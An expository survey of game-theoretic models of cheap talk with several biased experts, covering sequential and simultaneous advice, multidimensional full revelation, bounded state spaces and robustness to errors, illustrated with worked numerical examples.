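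In some other settings, speaking in turn is best. Evans and Reiche, in *Sequential Communication*, consider a choice among three decisions with one biased and one unbiased expert. Sequential public advice is always best for their decision-maker. Sometimes the unbiased expert should speak first, because going first silences that expert, and the decision-maker may prefer to replace the unbiased expert with a second biased one. Vaccari, in *Efficient communication in organizations*, assumes that lying lowers an expert's payoff, so his model is not one of cheap talk. For decisions between two options, he finds a single simple protocol that is efficient and robust to collusion, in which experts with opposing biases speak in turn.

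Krishna and Morgan assume that both experts know everything relevant, that the decision-maker knows their biases, and that lying carries no penalty. Their comparison is strongest where these assumptions hold, so it does not show that a decision-maker should always keep experts from hearing each other.

### Compromise when there are two issues

Two experts with opposing biases have nothing to agree on when the decision is a single number, but they can trade when it covers two issues. Miura's example is a tax on alcohol. If the only question is the total tax, an expert who wants it higher and one who wants it lower can't agree on a change. If they advise on separate taxes for wine and whiskey, they may both be happy with a wine tax that is too low for the decision maker and a whiskey tax that is too high.

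The bias now has a direction as well as a size. Miura counts two biases as opposing if the angle between them is at least 90 degrees. Some changes from the truth still please both experts unless the angle is 180 degrees, in which case every change hurts one of them.

The original self-serving test fails because both experts prefer some of the same actions to the truth. The first expert shifts the report slightly in whichever direction makes the second expert's best permissible answer one of those actions. The second expert gives that answer, which passes the test and benefits both.

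Miura proposes a stricter test, in which the decision-maker believes a correction only if it is not self-serving and doesn't push the action in a direction that would suit the first expert. The second expert then has to contest the first report and can no longer use a "correction" to complete a bargain. Under this test, two opposing experts can reveal the state fully, provided the range of possible states has no limits in any direction.

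If the angle is less than 90 degrees, no test works. The first expert can move the report a short way toward the second expert's ideal action. The second expert's best response is then to endorse the false report, whatever the decision-maker believes about other answers. The first expert also gains, because the two arrows point in similar directions. Miura (2014), in *Multidimensional cheap talk with sequential messages*, therefore concludes that opposing biases are necessary and sufficient for full revelation in this setting.

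*Sequential cheap talks* (Kawai, 2015) also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for sequential advice on several issues, but its equilibrium uses different beliefs. Glynia points out that Miura's decision-maker, like Krishna and Morgan's, has to follow one of the two recommendations, while Kawai's can choose an action that neither expert recommended.

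## Questions with several dimensions: asking each expert where interests agree

Experts who speak in turn about two taxes can strike a bargain at the decision-maker's expense, but having a second tax to decide helps the decision-maker when the experts report simultaneously. Battaglini showed in 2002 that if the state can be any point in the plane, two experts who both observe it and report simultaneously can reveal it fully, however large their biases, as long as the biases point along different lines.

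The state is now a pair of numbers, θ = (θ₁, θ₂), and so is the action, y = (y₁, y₂). The decision-maker's loss is the squared distance between the action and the state. Each expert's loss is the squared distance between the action and that expert's ideal, which is the state plus the expert's bias. Suppose the first expert's bias is (3, 0). This expert wants y₁ to be 3 higher than the decision-maker does and agrees with the decision-maker about y₂.

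If the second expert's bias were (0, 4), the solution would be easy to guess. The decision-maker would believe the first expert about the second issue and the second expert about the first. Neither expert's report would affect the decision on the issue where that expert is biased, so neither would have a reason to lie.

Battaglini's motivating example is the debate over the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives in 1977. Supporters of tighter rules talked almost entirely about health and the environment, and opponents about jobs. The example fits the model only loosely, because in the equilibrium the decision-maker listens to each side on the issue where that side has no bias, whereas these lobbies seem to have talked about the issues they cared about most.

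### A worked example

Now let the second expert's bias be (3, 4), so that both experts want more on the first issue. The second expert has a conflict of interest on each issue, but not along the line through the true state at right angles to (3, 4). Moving the action along this line away from the true state takes it further from the second expert's ideal, so the second expert prefers the true state to every other point on the line.

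To let each expert move the action only along their own conflict-free line, the decision-maker asks each one for the projection of the state on the other expert's bias, multiplied by the length of that bias to avoid division. The first expert reports 3θ₁ + 4θ₂, and the second reports 3θ₁.

If the state is (2, 5), the honest reports are 26 and 6. The decision-maker solves

3y₁ + 4y₂ = 26 and 3y₁ = 6,

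which gives y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 5, the true state.

The first expert's ideal action is (5, 5), so this expert's loss from reporting honestly is 3² = 9. Suppose the first expert reports 30 instead. The second expert's report still fixes y₁ at 2, so the lie only raises y₂ to 6. The action is then (2, 6), and the first expert's loss rises to 3² + 1² = 10. This expert wants a higher y₁, but none of their reports can raise it.

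The second expert's ideal is (5, 9), so an honest report gives this expert a loss of 3² + 4² = 25. Reporting 9 instead raises y₁ to 3, but with the first expert's report of 26, y₂ then falls to 4.25. The loss rises to 2² + 4.75², or about 26.6, because the gain on the first issue is smaller than the added loss on the second.

The general argument uses Pythagoras's theorem. If both experts are honest, the action is a distance |b| from each expert's ideal, where |b| is the length of that expert's bias. If one expert lies while the other is honest, the action moves some distance d at right angles to the liar's bias. The squared distance from the liar's ideal is then |b|² + d², which is smallest when d is zero, so the expert does best by telling the truth. In the example, d² is 1 for the first lie and 1.5625 for the second.

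Two experts are also enough when there are more than two issues, because either one can honestly supply the missing number for any direction at right angles to both biases.

### Why no two reports conflict

With a one-dimensional question, both experts reported the same number, and a lie produced a contradiction that the decision-maker had to punish. Here the experts report different numbers, each of which defines a line in the plane. The two lines aren't parallel, so they cross at exactly one point, and every pair of reports corresponds to a possible state. If the first expert lies and says 30, the decision-maker doesn't detect the lie, believes the state is (2, 6), and acts on that belief. The resulting action makes the lie unprofitable without any separate punishment.

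On an unbounded plane, as on an unbounded line, the decision-maker can get full revelation by punishing any disagreement between the experts with an action so far away that both would hate it. Battaglini's construction gets full revelation without punishments, so it doesn't need the strained beliefs that justify them. He argues that for the same reason it also survives occasional mistakes by the experts. It does rely on the plane being unbounded, because on a bounded set some pairs of reports would point to states that can't occur.

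The decision-maker also needs to know little about the biases, just the line along which each one lies. If the first expert's bias were (300, 0) or (−3, 0), the conflict-free line would be the same, and the same scheme would work. On a one-dimensional question, the decision-maker had to know at least which way each expert leaned.

Each expert can report the whole state, and the decision-maker can compute the one number needed from each report and ignore the rest. Then neither expert has to know the other's bias, as long as both trust the decision-maker to know it.

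### Slopes, not distances

The right angles come from the squared-distance loss, which makes an expert's indifference curves circles around the expert's ideal. With other losses the curves have other shapes, but the conflict-free line is still the tangent to the expert's indifference curve at the decision-maker's ideal action. If the region inside each curve is strictly convex, every other point on the tangent is worse for the expert than the decision-maker's ideal. Battaglini's general condition is that the two experts' tangents have different slopes, regardless of how far away the experts' ideals are.

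Suppose both experts have a bias of (3, 4), but the second expert cares four times as much about the first issue as about the second issue. The second expert's indifference curves are then ellipses, and the tangent is at right angles to (3, 1) instead of (3, 4). The decision-maker can ask the first expert for 3θ₁ + θ₂ and the second for 3θ₁ + 4θ₂ and learn both θ₁ and θ₂, even though the experts agree on the best action. All of this assumes that an expert's loss depends only on the gap between the action and the state, so that the slopes are the same in every state.

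With squared-distance losses, the method fails when the biases lie on one line through the origin. If they are (3, 0) and (6, 0), or (3, 0) and (−6, 0), a decision-maker following it asks both experts about θ₁ and neither about θ₂. Both would tell the truth about θ₂, but θ₁ is again a one-dimensional question, with all the problems of contradictory reports.

In theory, any departure from a common line is enough, but a very small one would be worrying in practice. With biases of (3, 0) and (3, 0.01), the decision-maker works out θ₂ by subtracting one report from the other and dividing by 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in either report shifts the action on the second issue by a full unit.

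### Secret deals and speaking in turn

Both experts in the worked example prefer the action (4, 6) to the truth, (2, 5), because it would cut the first expert's loss from 9 to 2 and the second's from 25 to 10. They could bring it about by reporting 36 and 12. But if the second expert reports 12, the first does better by reporting 32, which produces (4, 5) and a loss of 1. The second expert would then want to change their report too. Battaglini proves that with quadratic losses, whenever both experts prefer a joint lie to the truth, at least one of them would gain by changing their report. The lower-report rule for like biases on a line had no such protection against joint lies.

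Experts who speak in turn can both gain from a misreport without agreeing on it beforehand. If the first expert reports 30, the second hears this and can pick any action on the line 3y₁ + 4y₂ = 30. The second expert's best choice is (2.48, 5.64), which lowers the second expert's loss from 25 to 17.6 and the first expert's from 9 to 6.8. The first expert can predict this response, and so won't report honestly.

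Battaglini's remedy requires the two biases to be at right angles. The first speaker's lie moves the final action along the line of the second speaker's bias. When the biases are at right angles, the first speaker's interests agree with the decision maker's along that line, so the lie gains the speaker nothing. Miura's stricter test for the second report works for all opposing biases, so it covers many more cases.

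### One expert who ranks the issues

A decision-maker can sometimes learn from a single expert who has a conflict-free direction. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, an expert with a large bias on one issue had nothing credible to say. When there are two issues, however, the expert can compare them.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, give the example of a professor who exaggerates every student's ability. An employer learns nothing from hearing that a student is excellent, but may learn something from hearing which of two students is better, because the professor can't rank one higher without ranking the other lower.

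Suppose θ₁ and θ₂ are independent, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the expert's ideal action on each issue is b higher than the decision-maker's. The expert says only which of θ₁ and θ₂ is higher. The decision-maker then chooses 2/3 for that issue and 1/3 for the other. If the expert names the wrong issue, the two actions swap places, and the expert's loss rises by two-thirds of the difference between θ₁ and θ₂. The bias b cancels out, so the ranking is credible for any b.

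When b is at least 1/4, an expert who advises on each issue separately reveals nothing, and the average loss per issue is 1/12, or 0.083. Ranking two issues lowers it to 1/18, or 0.056. With N issues, the average loss is 1/(6(N + 1)), which is 0.015 for ten issues and approaches zero as N grows, because an issue's rank among many nearly reveals its value. Delegating the decisions would give a loss of b² per issue, regardless of the number of issues.

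The general result assumes that:

- the issues are interchangeable, meaning that the joint distribution of the states and both parties' payoffs stay the same if any two issues trade places (the issues may be correlated);
- payoffs add up across issues;
- for both parties, the gain from a higher action on an issue grows with the state on that issue.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. If the professor has a favorite student, or the employer already thinks highly of one of the students, the employer has reason to doubt the ranking. In the uniform example, suppose the bias is 0.5 on the first issue and 0.3 on the second. If the decision-maker takes the expert's ranking at face value, the expert will name the first issue whenever θ₁ + 0.2 exceeds θ₂. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that some comparison remains credible if the asymmetry is small enough, but often not when it is larger.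 They also show that if there are enough independent issues, and preferences and distributions vary only within limits, some of the issues will be similar enough to compare.

### When news about one issue is news about another

Levy and Razin's objection concerns experts whose conflict with the decision-maker is large. An expert with a bias of (3, 0) agrees with the decision-maker on the second issue and will report θ₂ truthfully if the two issues are independent. But suppose that both issues average zero and that θ₁ is, on average, half of θ₂. A decision-maker who hears that θ₂ is 4 will then raise y₂ to 4 and y₁ to 2, and the expert wants a higher y₁ than the decision-maker does.

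If the true state is (0, 0), an honest report gives the expert a loss of 9, while reporting θ₂ as 1.2 leads to the action (0.6, 1.2) and a loss of 7.2. An expert with a bias of 30 would report 12. The larger the bias, the more the expert distorts the answer on the issue where interests agree in order to gain on the issue where they don't.

Battaglini's two-expert model avoids this problem. In the direction where one expert's interests conflict with the decision-maker's, the other expert has already revealed the state, so what the first expert says about the rest doesn't change the decision-maker's estimate. As Levy and Razin point out in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, an undated working paper, this relies on both experts knowing exactly the same thing.

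*On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin, 2007) studies an extreme case of conflict, in which the expert compares actions on the dimension of conflict first and considers the other dimension only to break a tie. The expert therefore always sends a message that leads to the best action for them on the dimension of conflict. Two different messages can both be sent in equilibrium only if they lead to exactly the same action on that dimension.

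This is impossible when θ₁ tends to rise with θ₂. Any message meaning "θ₂ is high" would also raise the estimate of θ₁, so every expert would send it regardless of the truth, and the decision-maker would learn nothing. More generally, if the expected value of θ₁ crosses its overall average k times as θ₂ increases, the decision-maker takes at most k different actions in equilibrium. Levy and Razin's 2007 *Supplement* extends the bound to a family of preferences that includes quadratic losses. When the bias is large enough and grows in a fixed direction, at most k actions account for all but a tiny share of cases.

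The problem can arise even when the original issues are uncorrelated. It depends on whether the direction of conflict and the direction of agreement are related, and both directions depend on the expert's preferences. For example, an expert may want b more than the decision-maker does on each of two independent uniform issues. If the expert cares equally about both, they can truthfully report the exact difference between θ₁ and θ₂ however large b is, which halves the decision-maker's loss. Levy and Razin show that if the expert cares more about one issue, communication stops altogether once b is large enough.

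### How far the objection goes

An upper bound of k actions allows useful advice when k is 2 or more, but does not guarantee it. The working paper also argued that when the conflict is large, informative equilibria exist only by coincidence, and a slight change in the distribution or the preferences would eliminate them. That claim appears too strong. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2021), in *Signaling Games in Multiple Dimensions*, credit a 2019 paper by Sémirat with showing that when the state is uniformly distributed in two dimensions, an informative equilibrium with two messages exists for any bias.

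For example, suppose the two issues are independent and uniform, and the expert has a quadratic loss and a bias of (10, 46/9). The expert reports whether θ₂ is less than half of θ₁. If it is, the decision-maker chooses (2/3, 1/6), and otherwise (4/9, 11/18). When the state lies on the dividing line, the expert is indifferent between these two actions. In every other state, the expert prefers the action that follows an honest report. The decision-maker's total loss falls from 0.167 to 0.120, even though the expert's ideal action is always far outside the range of possible states.

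In this example, the two actions are at different distances from the dividing line, although the working paper's argument assumed that a large conflict would force the distances to be equal. The action (4/9, 11/18) is very slightly better for the expert in the direction of the bias, and with a bias this large, that slight advantage shifts the line noticeably.

How much detail a single expert can give depends on how the issues are distributed. Kazıklı and colleagues study independent issues with the same distribution and ask when an expert with a quadratic loss can reveal some weighted sum of them exactly. They find that this requires a normal distribution for some biases and a symmetric one for others. Independent normal variables with equal variances are a favorable case because their components along any two perpendicular directions are also independent, so information about the direction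 of agreement reveals nothing about the direction of conflict.

### Experts who want the same thing in every state

A salesperson on commission wants the customer to think well of the product whether it is good or bad. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh study experts like this, who care only about what the decision-maker believes. If the state has at least two dimensions and the decision-maker knows the expert's preferences, an informative equilibrium always exists. This holds even if the expert cares far more about one dimension than another, and however the dimensions are correlated.

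In one of their examples, a news network knows how serious two political scandals are. The seriousness of each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The network wants its audience to think both are serious, but it cares four times as much about the first. If it only said which was worse, it would always name the first.

A line through the middle of the square of possible states divides it in two, and the network says which side the state is on. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps the two sides. If the network preferred one message at the start, it must prefer the other at the end, so at some angle in between it is indifferent. In this example, that line runs from 0.32 on the left side of the square to 0.68 on the right. If the network plays up the second scandal, the audience estimates the pair at (0.44, 0.74); if it plays up the first, the estimate is (0.56, 0.26). Four times the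 first number plus the second is 2.5 either way, so the network has no reason to lie. The audience barely raises its estimate of the first scandal when the network plays it up, because it knows how much the network wants to do so.

If the expert's payoff is a weighted sum like this one, the same method can divide each region repeatedly, and the expert can reveal almost everything on all dimensions but one. The expert can also benefit from sharing information. Suppose a seller has two products whose qualities are independent and uniformly distributed, and the value of the buyer's alternative is uniformly distributed too. If the seller says which product is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

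This result is consistent with Levy and Razin's, even though an expert with a huge bias behaves almost like one who always wants more. The audience can choose an angle for the dividing line that makes the network exactly indifferent between its two messages, so the network is willing to tell the truth. Levy and Razin's expert still cares a little about the truth and uses it to break ties. That small preference determines the angle of the dividing line, and at that angle the expert may no longer be indifferent between the two messages.

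In the online appendix to their article, Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that as an expert's biases grow in fixed proportion, the gain from lying in an equilibrium like the network's shrinks toward zero relative to the stakes. Communication with a heavily biased expert therefore depends on whether the expert will bother to lie for such a small gain. It also depends on the decision-maker knowing how the expert weighs the issues. A customer who doesn't know which product pays the higher commission can't tell how far to discount the salesperson's favorite.

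## When the set of possible answers is bounded

Battaglini's method for two issues works only if the two lines the experts report cross at a possible state. If only part of the plane is possible, the lines can cross outside that part. Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate the problem with a policymaker who divides a fixed budget among education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education than the policymaker does, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Both analysts know which division would be best for the policymaker.

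Let θ₁ be the share that should go to education and θ₂ the share that should go to the military, with healthcare getting the rest. Suppose the left-wing analyst's bias is (0.2, 0) and the right-wing analyst's is (0, 0.2). Following Battaglini, the policymaker asks each analyst about the other's favorite item. If the state is (0.5, 0.3), the left-wing analyst should report 0.3 for the military and the right-wing analyst 0.5 for education.

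Suppose the right-wing analyst reports 0.8 for education instead. The two reports then add up to 110% of the budget. If spending could be negative, the policymaker would set healthcare at −10%, and the lie would only get the right-wing analyst extra education spending they don't want. But spending can't be negative, so the policymaker has to choose another allocation. Splitting the budget evenly between education and the military would give the right-wing analyst exactly what they want, (0.5, 0.5), so the policymaker needs a punishment after all.

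Lai, Lim and Wang (2014), in *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, illustrate the problem with an investor who has two advisers. If one recommends buying a lot of stocks and the other recommends buying a lot of bonds, the investor may wonder whether any economic conditions would justify buying that much of both.

In the budget example, good punishments are easy to find. The policymaker can cut each item by half of the overrun. After the lie above, this gives (0.75, 0.25), so the right-wing analyst gets less for the military than by telling the truth. A cruder punishment is to give everything to healthcare, which neither analyst ever prefers to the outcome of honest reports, however large their biases. The example also works if each item has a guaranteed minimum, as Ambrus and Takahashi note in a 2007 draft, because the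 analysts then advise on the money above the minimums.

### A test for any shape

On a one-dimensional question, the punishment had to avoid two intervals. With more dimensions, these intervals become balls. The actions that an expert with bias b prefers to the true state θ fill a ball of radius |b| centered at θ + b, with θ on the boundary.

If the first expert reports r and the second reports s, the response must lie outside two balls:

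- the ball of radius |b₁| around s + b₁, which contains the actions that would reward the first expert;
- the ball of radius |b₂| around r + b₂, which contains the actions that would reward the second.

The response must also be an average of possible states, since no other action is optimal under any belief. It therefore lies in the convex hull of the state space, the smallest set without dents or holes that contains every state. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that a fully revealing equilibrium exists exactly when, for every pair of reports, the two balls leave some point of the convex hull uncovered.

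As on a line, the prior probabilities of the states don't matter, because an expert who considers lying already knows the state, and the decision-maker may believe anything when the experts' reports conflict.

The test gives unlikely states the same weight as likely ones. Even a failure at the very edge of the state space matters because, as Meyer and colleagues point out, a decision-maker who can't deter small lies there also can't deter some larger ones. The prior does affect the average loss from these failures.

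Larger biases never make full revelation easier. If an expert's bias doubles in length, the ball of tempting actions doubles in radius and the true state stays on its boundary, so the new ball contains the old one. Two balls that covered the convex hull before therefore still cover it.

Full revelation is possible whenever the lengths of the two biases sum to at most half the greatest distance between two states. The balls are then too small to cover, together, the straight line between the two states that are furthest apart, so some point on that line is available as a punishment. In the budget example, the greatest distance is √2, so any two biases whose lengths sum to at most 0.7 allow full revelation, whatever their directions.

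### Disks and squares

Suppose the state can be any point in a disk of radius 1. Full revelation is then possible if and only if the biases point in exactly the same direction or neither bias is longer than 1.

When the directions are the same, the decision-maker can act on whichever report lies less far in that direction, as with like biases on a line. When both biases are short, the decision-maker can find a punishment on the edge of the disk. The actions that would tempt the first expert form a ball, and one diameter of the disk is at right angles to the line from the disk's center to the ball's center. Each end of this diameter is at least 1 away from the ball's center, so neither end tempts the first expert. The two ends are 2 apart, and the ball of actions that would tempt the second expert is at most 2 across, so it can't contain both ends, and at least one of them deters both experts.

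Two experts with opposing biases of 0.9 can fully reveal a state on the disk, because the decision-maker can punish them by moving the action sideways, in the second dimension. They can't do this if the state lies on a line between −1 and 1, because the sizes of their biases add up to more than half the width of the range.

When one bias is longer than 1, even a tiny bias in the other expert can prevent full revelation. Suppose the biases are (−1.2, 0) and (0, 0.1). They are at right angles, which would be ideal for Battaglini's method on the unbounded plane. But if the state is (1, 0), at the right-hand edge of the disk, the first expert prefers every other point in the disk to the truth. So when the second expert reports (1, 0), the decision-maker has to choose (1, 0), whatever the first expert says.

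The second expert can exploit this. If the true state is about (0.995, −0.1), the second expert wants (0.995, 0), and claiming (1, 0) gets them almost exactly that. The decision-maker can't punish this lie without giving the first expert a reason to lie when the state really is (1, 0).

Suppose θ₁ and θ₂ can each be anything from 0 to 1, so the possible states form a square. Full revelation is possible however large the biases are if they lie in the same quadrant, meaning that the experts don't want to move either issue in opposite directions. If both experts want more on both issues, the decision-maker chooses the corner (0, 0) whenever their reports conflict. This corner is at least as far from each expert's ideal as the true state is, so neither gains by lying. The biases (3, 0) and (3, 4) from the earlier worked example lie in the same quadrant.

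If the experts' biases lie in different quadrants, full revelation is impossible whenever one expert's bias is larger than 1/2 in size on each issue. For example, when the truth is (0, 0), an expert with a bias of (0.6, 0.6) prefers every other point in the square. This does not prevent full revelation if the second expert's bias is (0.01, 0.3), because the second expert never wants to claim (0, 0) falsely. If the second expert's bias is (−0.01, 0.3), they want to make that false claim in a few states, such as (0.01, 0), and full revelation fails.

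This condition is sufficient but not necessary for full revelation to be impossible. Biases of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) don't meet it, but they also rule out full revelation.

### Very large biases

Ambrus and Takahashi pay particular attention to large biases because people who become experts on an issue often have strong views about it or financial interests in it. Specialist legislative committees, for example, may attract members with extreme preferences.

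As an expert's bias grows, the boundary of the ball of tempting actions flattens out, so within a bounded state space it is almost a straight line. Ambrus and Takahashi credit this observation to Levy and Razin. If the bias points in the direction (p, q), the line is perpendicular to it. Such an expert cares almost entirely about the score py₁ + qy₂, which measures how far the action goes in the direction of the bias. The expert's worst points are those with the lowest score.

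Two biases are called similar, relative to a given state space, if at least one state is a worst point for both experts. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that in a closed and bounded state space, similar biases allow full revelation at any length. If the biases aren't similar, full revelation fails once they are long enough. (A sentence after the proof in the published article gives this answer the wrong way round, but Meyer and colleagues restate the result correctly.)

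A shared worst point is sufficient because the decision-maker can choose it whenever the experts' reports conflict. It is also necessary. Let w₁ be a worst point for the first expert and w₂ a worst point for the second, and suppose the first reports w₂ while the second reports w₁. If the state is w₁, the first expert has lied, and any action that scores higher than w₁ on their scale rewards the lie. If the state is w₂, the second expert has lied, and any action that scores higher than w₂ on their scale rewards the lie. The action chosen after these reports must therefore be a worst point for both experts.

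When the directions differ, a shared worst point must be a corner. A disk has no corners, so on a disk only identical directions are similar. In the budget example, the shared worst point is the corner where healthcare gets the whole budget.

That corner stops working if the left-wing analyst also wants to take money from the military. Suppose their bias is (1.2, −0.6), while the right-wing analyst's is still (0, 0.2). The left-wing analyst now prefers every other division to spending everything on the military, even when that is the right division. The right-wing analyst can therefore claim that the military needs the whole budget when it needs only 90%, and the policymaker cannot punish the claim without also encouraging the left-wing analyst to lie.

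Further rounds of talk don't solve the problem when the biases are very large. If the experts contradict each other, they could choose their later messages at random, so that a liar couldn't predict the action. Experts with squared-distance losses dislike this uncertainty, so it acts as an extra punishment. But a bounded space limits how uncertain the action can be, and therefore how severe this punishment can be.

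At best, the uncertainty shrinks the radius of a forbidden ball from |b| to √(|b|² − D²), where D is half the greatest distance between two states. On the unit disk, where D is 1, this reduces a radius of 1.2 to 0.66, but a radius of 10 only to 9.95. Extra rounds may therefore help when the biases are moderate. But Ambrus and Takahashi prove that if sufficiently large biases in given directions rule out full revelation in one round, they also rule it out in any number of rounds.

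Two heavily biased experts can still be useful when full revelation is impossible. Suppose the state is in the unit square and the biases are (6, 6) and (−6, 6). The experts want to move the decision in opposite directions on the first issue, but both want a higher decision on the second. The decision-maker can ask both about θ₂, act on the lower report and choose 1/2 on the first issue. If the issues are independent and uniform, the decision-maker learns θ₂ exactly, and the expected loss falls from 0.167 to 0.083.

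Ambrus and Takahashi prove a more general result for state spaces with at least two dimensions. Unless the biases point in exactly opposite directions, some equilibrium is better for the decision-maker than babbling, and its value does not shrink to zero as the biases grow. The proof needs only mild conditions on the prior, mainly that the average state is not on the boundary.

### Boundedness or dimension

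On a line, biases are similar when, and only when, they point in the same direction. The one-dimensional results therefore follow the same rule as those for disks and squares. Similar biases allow full revelation however large they are, while other biases allow it only when they are small enough. Ambrus and Takahashi conclude from this that whether the state space is bounded matters more than how many dimensions it has. One-dimensional advice looked much less promising than multidimensional advice largely because economists were comparing a bounded interval with an unbounded plane.

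The set of answers may be bounded because the decision-maker can take only certain actions, or because some actions would never be best. Meyer and colleagues report that when the decision-maker can take only some of the actions that might be best, the shape of this feasible set determines whether full revelation is possible.

They also show that an unbounded set isn't always enough when the decision-maker knows the directions of the biases but not their lengths, which could be arbitrarily large. Suppose the only limit is that the action on the second issue can't be negative, and the experts want opposite things on the first issue.

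If both experts want less on the second issue, with biases along (1, −1) and (−1, −1), the decision-maker can punish conflicting reports by choosing a high enough action on that issue. Full revelation is then possible, even though no action is worst for both experts because the decision-maker could always choose more. If both want more on the second issue, with biases along (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the decision-maker would have to punish them by choosing less. Full revelation fails when the right action on that issue is already zero, because the decision-maker can't go lower. If the decision-maker knew the sizes of the biases, an action far enough away would deter both experts.

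Ambrus and Takahashi add two caveats to the claim that one-dimensional and multidimensional models give the same qualitative results. One is that a one-dimensional model may make similar biases seem more common than they are. The chance that two randomly drawn bias directions are similar is 1/2 on a line, 1/4 in a square, less than one in a thousand in a ten-dimensional cube, and zero in a disk. Economists who reduce a multidimensional question to one dimension should therefore pay more attention to opposing biases than to similar ones.

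Ambrus and Takahashi consider it a more serious caveat that the existence results allow the decision-maker to hold implausible beliefs after the reports conflict. A policymaker who gave everything to healthcare because two reports exceeded the budget by 1% would be following an equilibrium, but a rather implausible one. If the decision-maker must respond to small disagreements with small adjustments, full revelation on the disk is impossible whenever the two biases point in different directions, however small they are. The impossibility results don't have this weakness, since ruling out implausible beliefs can only remove equilibria. In their 2007 draft, Ambrus and Takahashi say they consider these results more valuable for this reason.

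## Noise, small mistakes and believable punishments

Suppose the state lies between 0 and 1, and two experts have opposing biases of 0.2. The upward-biased expert reports 0.51 and the other reports 0.50. To deter both from lying, the decision-maker must choose an action of at most 0.11 or at least 0.90, and Battaglini's rule for this case picks 0. But the most likely explanation for the disagreement is that one expert misread the state by 0.01. If so, even the mildest of these punishments gives the decision-maker a loss of 0.15, almost twice the average loss from ignoring both experts.

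The model allows such a response because it assumes that experts never make mistakes. Economists have responded by limiting what the decision-maker may believe after a conflict, limiting how far the action may move, or including errors in the game so that everyone can plan for them. An equilibrium can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Beliefs that allow for error

Battaglini tests beliefs using a version of his game in which each expert occasionally observes a random state instead of the true one, without knowing it. In this version, Bayes' rule gives a belief after incompatible reports. A belief after such reports in the original game passes the test only if it is the limit of these beliefs as the chance of error goes to zero.

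Suppose each expert errs one time in a hundred. When two honest reports differ, there is a 99.5% chance that exactly one expert has erred, and this chance approaches 100% as errors become rarer. After hearing 0.50 and 0.51, the decision-maker should therefore believe that one of the two is the state, and the best action lies between them or at one of them.

Every action in that range would reward one of the experts for lying. If the state is 0.50, the upward-biased expert gains from any action above 0.50 and below 0.90, so only 0.50 in that range would deter this expert. But if the state is 0.51, the downward-biased expert gains from an action of 0.50. Trusting one expert more than the other doesn't help, because any weighting of the two reports gives an action in the same range.

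The lower-report rule for experts with like biases also fails the test. It requires the decision-maker to be certain that the higher report is false, whereas Bayes' rule gives some weight to both reports. If mistaken observations are uniformly distributed and both experts are equally prone to error, the weights in the running example are equal, so an upward-biased expert who reports 0.5 when the state is 0.4 moves the action to 0.45.

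So far this rules out only truthful equilibria. Checking only those is usually enough, but that shortcut relies on being free to choose what the listener believes when the reports conflict, and the test removes that freedom. Battaglini points out that each expert might instead report only a set containing the state, with the state as the only point in both sets. He rules out these equilibria too, but only when both biases are large enough. His scheme for two issues on an unbounded plane passes the test.

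### Small disagreements, small responses

Ambrus and Takahashi restrict the action instead of the belief. Their condition, diagonal continuity, requires the action to approach the one for a given state as both experts' observations approach that state. Slightly wrong observations then lead to only slightly wrong actions, even if the decision-maker wrongly thinks the experts are infallible.

The lower-report rule fails Battaglini's test but satisfies diagonal continuity, since reports of 0.50 and 0.51 lead to an action of 0.50. With opposing biases on a line, no fully revealing equilibrium satisfies diagonal continuity. In the opening example, the punishment stays about 0.4 away from the two reports, however close they are to each other.

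A second issue gives the decision-maker more ways to respond, but near the edge of a bounded set there may still be too few. Suppose the state lies in a disk of radius 1 and the biases are (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). The first expert reports (−0.704, −0.710) and the second reports (−0.710, −0.704), so each claims slightly more on the issue where they are biased. The decision-maker cannot deny both experts the extra amount, because that would mean choosing (−0.710, −0.710), which is just outside the disk. Any nearby point inside the disk would reward one of the two possible lies. The closest action that deters both lies is about 0.14 away, although the reports differ by less than 0.01.

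Ambrus and Takahashi prove that the same thing happens on any bounded set in the plane with a smooth edge, unless the biases point in the same direction. Corners don't always make full revelation possible. In a square, diagonal continuity rules it out, however small the biases are, if one expert wants more on both issues and the other wants less on at least one.

Partial revelation can still satisfy the condition. If there are at least two issues and the biases aren't exactly opposite, Ambrus and Takahashi construct an equilibrium in which each expert reports which of a set of nested shells contains the state. The shells are numbered so that both experts prefer the actions linked to lower numbers, and the decision-maker acts on the higher of the two reported numbers. An expert therefore can't gain by exaggerating unless the other does too, and a small disagreement between the reports shifts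 the action only slightly.

### Experts whose biases are unknown

Meyer and colleagues use the same continuity condition, which they call robustness, in a setting where the decision-maker doesn't know exactly what the experts want. The decision-maker knows a range of directions in which each expert's bias might point, but the bias can have any length. The set of possible actions is convex, meaning it contains every point on the line between any two of its members.

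When an expert's bias can be arbitrarily large, the decision-maker can no longer deter a lie by overshooting the expert's ideal point. An expert with a very large bias would accept almost any sideways movement in exchange for a small gain in the favored direction. A punishment therefore works only if it doesn't move the action in that direction at all. If it meets this condition, it works however far it moves the action.

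Suppose the possible actions form a square, and the decision-maker knows only that neither expert wants less than the decision-maker does on either issue. One expert reports (0.50, 0.51) and the other reports (0.51, 0.50). Choosing the corner (0, 0) would deter both experts, but so would choosing (0.50, 0.50), because it is no higher than either report on either issue.

The lower-report rule is the one-dimensional version of what Meyer and colleagues call the min rule. In general, the decision-maker scores each report in the direction of each expert's bias, then chooses the point that has the lower of the two scores in each direction. For biases along (3, 0) and (3, 4), the scores are 3y₁ and 3y₁ + 4y₂. The report (2, 5) scores 6 and 26, while (2.4, 4.5) scores 7.2 and 25.2. The lower scores are 6 and 25.2, so the decision-maker chooses the action (2, 4.8).

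Convexity is the reason that full revelation in this setting never requires large punishments for small disagreements. If some distant action deters both experts, the decision-maker can move only part of the way toward it. The intermediate actions are all available, and the distance needed shrinks as the reports get closer. (The proof assumes that the range of bias directions has finitely many extreme directions. They give a three-dimensional counterexample in which the range is a circular cone.)

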